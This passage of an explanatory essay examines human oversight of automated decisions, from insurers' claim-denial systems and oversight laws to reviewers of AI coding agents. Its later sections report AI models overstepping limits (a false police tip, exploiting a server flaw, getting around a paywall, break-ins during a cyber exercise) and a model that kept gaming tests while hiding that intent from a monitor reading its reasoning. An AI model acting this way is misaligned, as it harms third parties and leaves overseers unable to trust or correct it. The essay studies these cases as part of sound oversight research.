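Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine tests and that nobody loses care, because the reviews happen after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could refuse claims without examining them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the work on the system, said that it identified claims Cigna was entitled to refuse and that reviewing each by hand would waste money. His argument has some force if the list is medically sound, since a doctor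 can put careful judgment into a list once instead of repeating it 300,000 times. But Cigna told patients in its letters that a medical director had found their particular treatment unnecessary.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and let some of them pursue claims under state competition law. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions its plans required of them because they controlled PXDX. Drozd rejected this argument, saying it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

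At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. Cigna (2025) has since denied in its formal answer that PXDX is an "algorithm". The two sides are now arguing over whether the case can proceed on behalf of a class of patients, with written arguments due to continue until February 2027.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

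In November 2023 patients' families sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, alleging that it had used a prediction in place of doctors' judgment to end coverage for older people recovering in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the government's health coverage for people over 65. The prediction came from nH Predict, a tool that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, uses to estimate how long a patient will stay in a facility, based on similar patients in the past.

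UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve coverage but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide each one by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge, for example by arranging help at home, and to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies.

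That last use could matter even if every doctor decides independently. Suppose each review carries a 5 percent chance that a patient who still needs care wrongly loses coverage. If an early predicted discharge date leads coordinators to review her four times instead of once, her risk rises from 5 percent to about 19 percent. No public evidence so far shows that this happened, but a court that asked only whether doctors had read the prediction would miss this effect.

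A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth. This finding fits the families' account but does not prove it. The refusal rate covers several kinds of facility, but UnitedHealth has given evidence that it uses nH Predict only in skilled nursing facilities. NaviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, which could have raised refusals even without the tool.

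In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Two contract claims survived. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the outcome need not hinge on whether nH Predict was accurate.

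In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on the purpose of nH Predict, the work of its internal AI review board, and the pay and evaluation of its coordinators since 2017. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) excludes the tool's data, rules and source code, and leaves open whether the tool decides coverage. The records on pay may be especially useful because they could show whether coordinators had to keep patients' stays close to the prediction. If they did, their freedom to disagree with it meant little. A May 2026 schedule had the case ready for trial in December 2027, though the court has since moved some earlier deadlines.

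### Laws that require a human decision

State legislatures responded to these disputes by protecting the doctor's role. Their laws differ in how much they ask of the doctor:

| State | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | A licensed clinician, not software, must decide whether care is medically necessary |
| Texas | September 2025 | Insurers may not use an automated system to make a refusal, even in part |
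| Maryland | October 2025 | Tools must take account of the patient's own record, and insurers must review the tools' performance every quarter |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal and use independent medical judgment |

A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds would have trouble showing the independent judgment that Arizona requires. Where a law only stops software from making the decision, an insurer can argue, as Cigna did in California, that the doctor who signs has made it. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. They also generally do not cover Medicare Advantage or the many employer plans that pay claims from the employer's own money, because federal law governs those.

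The federal agency that runs Medicare told Advantage plans in 2024 that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending a patient's coverage. In January 2026 it began a six-year test of AI in traditional Medicare, which had seldom required approval before treatment. In six states, technology companies now screen requests for a short list of procedures, including some skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, so the clinician works for a business that earns more when requests are refused. Officials have promised to audit the decisions, and the value of the clinician's review may depend on whether those audits include refusals that nobody appealed.

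### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these start from the wrong assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that none of those seven defined the term precisely.

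Green's main objection is that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green cites experiments in which people followed bad advice and rejected good advice. Explanations often failed to help, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it. A ban on solely automated decisions is weaker still, since an agency can satisfy it by having someone approve every decision the algorithm makes.

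Green also objects that having a human reviewer protects the people who chose the system. Officials can praise a tool's accuracy when they introduce it, then blame the reviewer when it fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detectives should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

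He would make agencies justify a system before using it. They would first ask whether its use is acceptable, then how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in open tests. Software could do most of the work if the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable, while people should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable. In other cases, people should remain in charge unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would test it with ordinary volunteers and then with its own staff, publish the results, and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule requiring its city council to approve surveillance technology.

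An insurer could run such a test cheaply by putting 100 claims that it ought to pay into a doctor's batch of refusals and counting how many the doctor approves. A doctor who never opens the files will approve none of them.

Defenders of case review can argue that Green's evidence comes largely from people judging predictions. A benefits officer who checks a payslip establishes a fact, and may do that well even if she would be bad at forecasting crime. The Allegheny hotline workers also caught many wrong scores when they could see the original records. Green acknowledges that study but cites others in which an algorithm's errors made experts' decisions worse.

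Accuracy is also only one reason to have a reviewer. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist whom Green cites, argues that individual justice needs human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof and two other law professors add that a person may be there to give reasons, treat someone with respect or slow a process down. They want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs the person has and provide what that job requires. A doctor who has to explain a refusal needs to have read the file, no matter how accurate the list behind the refusal is.

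Green would keep human review where tests support it, so the disagreement is partly about what an agency should do before it has any evidence. His default would have protected the Australian student, because averaging was unreliable and staff would have kept asking for payslips. But public approval alone might not have helped her. Robodebt began as a national budget measure, and ministers presented it as a way to recover money from people who had been overpaid. The royal commission wanted similar proposals in future to go to ministers with the legal advice attached, and agencies to publish their rules so that independent experts could test them.

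## Supervising AI decision systems in 2025 and 2026: where the earlier cases apply and where they do not

Green wanted agencies to test whether people could oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do it. The history of insurance, lending, sentencing and benefits suggests five things that such tests should look for:

1. Reviewers approve cases more routinely as the number of cases grows, like the Cigna doctors who signed refusals in batches.
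2. Reviewers override less often when they have to explain an override but not an approval, like loan officers in the 1990s.
3. Outsiders who can see how cases turned out find errors before the institution does, like the claimants and lawyers in Michigan.
4. Power moves to whoever chooses the facts that go into the rule, as it moved to federal prosecutors.
5. Known errors last for years if the rule is slow to change, like the British government's annuity prices.

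Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. A person who approves an agent's next step does much the same job as a case reviewer but has more reason to be careful. A programmer whose agent deletes the wrong files has to deal with the loss, while a loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant usually never learns of the mistake.

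### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. That rate alone is little evidence of inattention, because attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe.

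Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one, though the command never ran. Like hiding valid claims in an insurance doctor's batch of refusals, this tests reviewers on a case where the researchers already know the right answer. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused permission. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

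Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate AI program that judges each action before the agent carries it out. The published totals are enough to fill in this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. A human reviewer behind the classifier would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The hotline workers in Allegheny County did much better when their score was wrong, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, while the testers mostly had a line of text.

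*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, a 2026 commentary on the experiment, compares the decline during a session with the one Norman Mackworth found around 1950, when people watching for rare signals got much worse within half an hour. But the testers who saw more than 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. None of them was working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users.

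Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions in which users approved commands by hand, and in 2.4 percent of those that used the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which method to use, perhaps for different kinds of work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to get rid of the approval requests, which slow its customers down.

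In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default for individuals and small teams. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. With the classifier on, people see fewer requests and a larger share of them are doubtful, much as a mortgage model can approve the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to an underwriter.

Users paid more attention to the plans that Claude Code writes before starting work, and rejected 39 percent of them. Some users may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different program, so the figure does not show that they would have noticed a dangerous step.

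### Reviewing code for months

Programmers who check finished code also approved more of it over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had proposed for public software projects, over about seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1 percent of the proposals in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second half. Between the first and last tenths of the reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

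The agents may have improved. All four main agents received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. The proposals did not become smaller, so easier work probably does not explain the change. Approvals of human programmers' code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone.

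To tell whether reviewers approved more out of habit or because the code had improved, Yu and colleagues estimated the effects of the date and of each reviewer's experience together. Experience predicted approval, while the date hardly mattered. If better code were the main reason, the date should have mattered more. However, experience grows with time, so the two effects are hard to separate reliably. The reviewers who became most approving also cut their comments most, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habit, but better code would need fewer comments too. A project could test which explanation is right by inserting known faults into some proposals, as Anthropic did with commands.

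Experienced users of Claude Code supervised it differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.) Anthropic noted that some experienced users may have wanted to give the agent this independence from the start and only later changed the settings.

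Users seem to have moved from reviewing individual cases to monitoring the agent, rather than lost interest. This could still weaken oversight, because the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and users can miss more in a longer stretch. The study counted interruptions but did not establish how many stopped a mistake.

### Losing practice

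Staff hired after a scoring tool is introduced, like later recruits to the Allegheny hotline, may never practice judging cases without it, and even experts can lose some of their skill at doing so.

In Poland, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four clinics that introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) compares only procedures that the doctors did without the tool. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced the tool and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomized, so differences between the patients in the two periods may explain part of the fall.

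In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, mostly junior, learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, with half randomly assigned to use an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what a reviewer has to do. The experiment covered one short lesson, so it does not show how large the gap would be after a year. But a company whose current reviewers test as capable cannot assume that its future reviewers will be capable too.

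### When only a refusal needs an explanation

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether people override a system less often when only those who override it must explain themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, described a similar problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warning that operators may accept a system's answer because they fear the consequences of overriding one that later proves right. This is plausible, but the EDPS did not measure how often it happens.

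A shortage of time alone could produce the effect. Suppose a reviewer has seven hours for 100 cases and needs two minutes to approve a case or 20 to override one and write out the reasons. She can override at most 12 cases and still finish. If the system is wrong in 20 cases, at least eight mistakes will get through, however good her judgment is. Her manager would see an override rate of 12 percent and might conclude that the system is right 88 percent of the time.

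An employer could test this by asking some reviewers, chosen at random, to explain a sample of their approvals as well. If their overrides rose and more of the resulting decisions were correct, requiring explanations only for overrides had been suppressing useful disagreement. The pay and evaluation records that UnitedHealth must hand over may also provide evidence, though it will be less clear than an experiment's.

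### Who found the errors of 2026

On 18 July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page had not described anyone.

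Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days after that. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the message in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached them. The police called the delay unacceptable.

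Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other kinds of cases. Among them are cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and cases in which it got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world effects. Most came from what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

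The police had the tip in their records for almost twelve weeks, but they could not have recognised the error the way a person can recognise a stranger's debt in their own credit file. Only Anthropic had the log that showed the error, so the expectation that outsiders find errors first was wrong here.

It did better in two other cases that year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network as an exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had the logs because it had run the tests itself, and it published the findings in August.

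Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the other case. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what a model did, for tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and had found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. METR did not find the error, but Anthropic might not have found it then without having to prepare the records for METR.

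Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to review them. The search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious, which is some evidence that it worked. It is weaker evidence that the search would catch kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet recognised, because Claude might miss in a log what it had also failed to see as wrong while doing the task.

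These cases suggest a narrower expectation, that errors come to light when somebody has the records and a reason to search them. An outside evaluator can provide that reason even if the company keeps the records.

### Who sets the inputs

A user who approves every command decides each case. When a classifier decides instead, the outcome depends on its rules and the facts it receives, and Anthropic chooses most of both. Customers can add rules, and a company's account administrators can choose the setting for all its staff.

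The choice of facts given to a classifier can matter a great deal. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into logs of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12 percent of them. Anthropic then reduced the miss rate to 7 percent, mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public or private. Without that information, a classifier cannot distinguish a routine transfer of code to a private repository from a leak of the same code to a public one.

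By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's text-based version had written standing permissions that let certain commands run without case-by-case approval. Many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost any command. The share of users with standing permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Case-by-case review declined faster than it ever had in banking, and users chose to give it up to save time.

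The break-ins show what can happen when an input is false. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A sentencing judge who never heard about the gun similarly applied the guidelines correctly to a false description of the crime. The configuration mistake left traces in the logs, but lawyers who agreed on a fact bargain had strong reasons to leave no record of it.

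### Thirty-five seconds to stop, ten weeks to notice

AI companies can change their systems much faster than Parliament could change the price of an annuity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. During training, OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models off the live internet and can stop them through a central system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job, and output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

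That last feature reverses the 1808 arrangement, under which annuity sales continued until Parliament acted. Goulburn's later power to suspend sales was closer to it, but somebody still had to persuade him that the prices were wrong.

The 35 seconds also start only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the model. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia tip, and the run that produced it had presumably ended long before then, so a faster stop would have made no difference. Stopping a model is useful when monitoring catches the problem while it is happening, so OpenAI built Control Room to work with its monitoring systems.

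Anthropic announced a check of this kind on 31 August, less than four weeks after AISI's report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the false tip, because that model was supposed to have internet access. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

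When a company finds a fault in a system it controls, the fault need not last for years. But frequent changes make validation harder. It may take 18 to 24 months to see how well borrowers repay, and if a lender's supplier updates the model every two months, the model will have changed nine to twelve times by then. The first complete results may be little help in judging the current version.

### What the law asks of reviewers

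The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes several uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits and helping judges apply the law. Under Article 14, whoever builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

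Article 14 is more specific than laws that only forbid decisions made by software alone. It lists what an overseer must be able to do, but sets no minimum for how often the overseer must succeed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have been given everything on that list, including a warning about automation bias, and most of them might still have approved the dangerous command.

While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials of each high-risk use to test whether people could benefit from good advice and reject bad advice. In its author's own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article argued that nobody should use a system in its existing form if oversight could not prevent its biases. The final Act does not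 require these trials.

Companies were due to start meeting most of the high-risk duties in August 2026. In July, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay may lead to better checks, because a duty that nobody knows how to meet can easily produce only paperwork. Until December 2027, a lender in Europe can adopt an AI system without the protections of Article 14, though data protection law still gives applicants some rights.

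The EDPS report lists twelve false assumptions about human oversight. Two concern the system, which is assumed to operate only in the conditions its designers expected and to hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems work together, such as the assumptions that a recommendation does not influence the person who receives it and that explanations improve oversight. The other three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have suitable intentions.

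A formal role can conceal a lack of power. In 2020, for example, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In another example, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and the accuracy of both new and experienced radiologists fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

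The report's most useful proposal is a presumption of automation. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS would have the organisation treat the system as though it made the decisions alone. An insurer could then no longer treat a doctor's signature as its main safeguard and would need others. EDPS suggests audits, checks on samples of decisions, enough time for each review, and feedback from the people affected. The report has no legal force and does not set out to interpret the law.

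An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state. The law does not cover the banks and insurers that use those models, and bank regulators had just left generative AI out of SR 26-2. An audit's value will depend on what the auditor examines. Anthropic's instructions banned submitting anything destructive, so an auditor who read only those might have been satisfied. Checking a sample of test logs might have uncovered the Philadelphia tip.

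### Why a model is harder to inspect than a table

Anyone who had the burial list and could do arithmetic could check the Northampton life table, as the Registrar-General did decades later. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers set during training, and none of them is a recognizable quantity like the death rate at age 40. An inspector can read every number without learning why the model refused a particular applicant.

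A table also stays the same until somebody changes it, and inspection does not alter it. Mortgage lenders asked fewer questions once a borrower scored 620, and lawyers withheld facts about guns from judges, but these reactions to the rules did not change the credit score or the sentencing grid. In a learned model, the training that produces the rule can respond to the check.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without writing a working program. It often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, so a second model could catch it by reading that text. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model largely stopped stating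 that intention but went on cheating. This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training makes penalised behaviour less common, and here the penalised behaviour was talking about cheating.

A supervisor who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. Similarly, after the PROTECT Act, open departures fell, but nobody could say how many had been replaced by hidden bargains. Baker and colleagues also checked what the model did, which showed that its actions did not match its reasoning, and they advised developers against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning. A bank that buys a model would probably be unable to make that second check or find out what the supplier had penalised.

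### Why a model can be easier to question than a loan officer

Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues argued the opposite in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They wrote that human decision-makers are opaque too and may not know their own reasons. If a loan officer refuses a Black applicant, nobody can erase the officer's memory of the meeting and repeat it with the same applicant as a white person. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one fact and run the case again, and can also ask what outcome its builders told it to predict and which data they used. An officer makes those choices without writing them down.

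Suppose a lender reruns 1,000 old applications through its model after changing only the applicants' names, and 30 decisions change. Many AI models do not always give the same answer to the same input, so the lender also reruns the original applications, and ten decisions change. The names therefore probably account for about 20 of the 30 changes. The Justice Department could not run a test like this on Deposit Guaranty's branch officers, so it had to compare thousands of different applicants.

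Anthropic used the method on one of its break-ins. It edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then gave it to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found that the model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, so the false claim about the simulation did not fully explain the behaviour. No court could replay Freddie Booker's sentencing with a different drug quantity to learn how much the quantity had influenced the judge.

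Changing an applicant's name in a rerun does not change their address or borrowing history, which may account for much of the effect of race. A rerun can show that a model would refuse someone again, but not whether that person would have repaid, so the feedback is still one-sided. And if a model behaves differently when a case looks like a test, a rerun may not show what it does in ordinary use.

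The larger obstacle is access to the data and the algorithm. Kleinberg and his colleagues made their argument conditional on rules that require organisations to keep both and let investigators examine them. In the UnitedHealth case, the March 2026 order left out nH Predict's data, rules and source code, so the patients' families cannot examine the algorithm, even though it is in principle better evidence than a doctor's memory.

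### Gradual disempowerment

All of these tests assume that some person or institution can act on the results. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues question whether that will remain true. They argue that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies partly because they need workers and customers. If AI can fill more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

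Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could happen without any AI system rebelling, and that it could become permanent. A company that keeps people in every decision may lose business to one that does not, so each company has reason to remove them even if all would prefer to keep them. Companies that no longer need many workers might then use their wealth to influence governments, and governments that collect most of their taxes from AI-run companies might worry less about voters.

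Lending supports part of this argument. Banks reduced overrides because scoring was cheaper and legally safer, and no one had to decide that loan officers' judgment was worthless. Users of Claude Code gave up individual approvals for similar reasons. But judges regained much of their power after 18 years, Michigan put employees back into fraud decisions, and Australia repaid its unlawful debts.

Critics of the disempowerment argument say that people with reliable AI systems could use them to protect their own influence. An AI adviser might help a citizen challenge a benefits decision or help a regulator search millions of records. They add that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and would have reason to act if they saw themselves losing power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that seeing the loss may not be enough when anyone who holds back from using AI alone falls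 behind those who don't.

The earlier cases cannot settle this disagreement. In those cases, judges, tribunals, journalists and legislators reversed the worst decisions, and none of them relied on the rule they were judging. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which those institutions also depend on AI. The banking cases do suggest how to weaken the competitive pressure. A single bank that insists on careful human review has higher costs than its rivals, but a regulator can require the same review of every bank, provided its own staff can still tell whether reviewers examined a decision carefully or only signed it.
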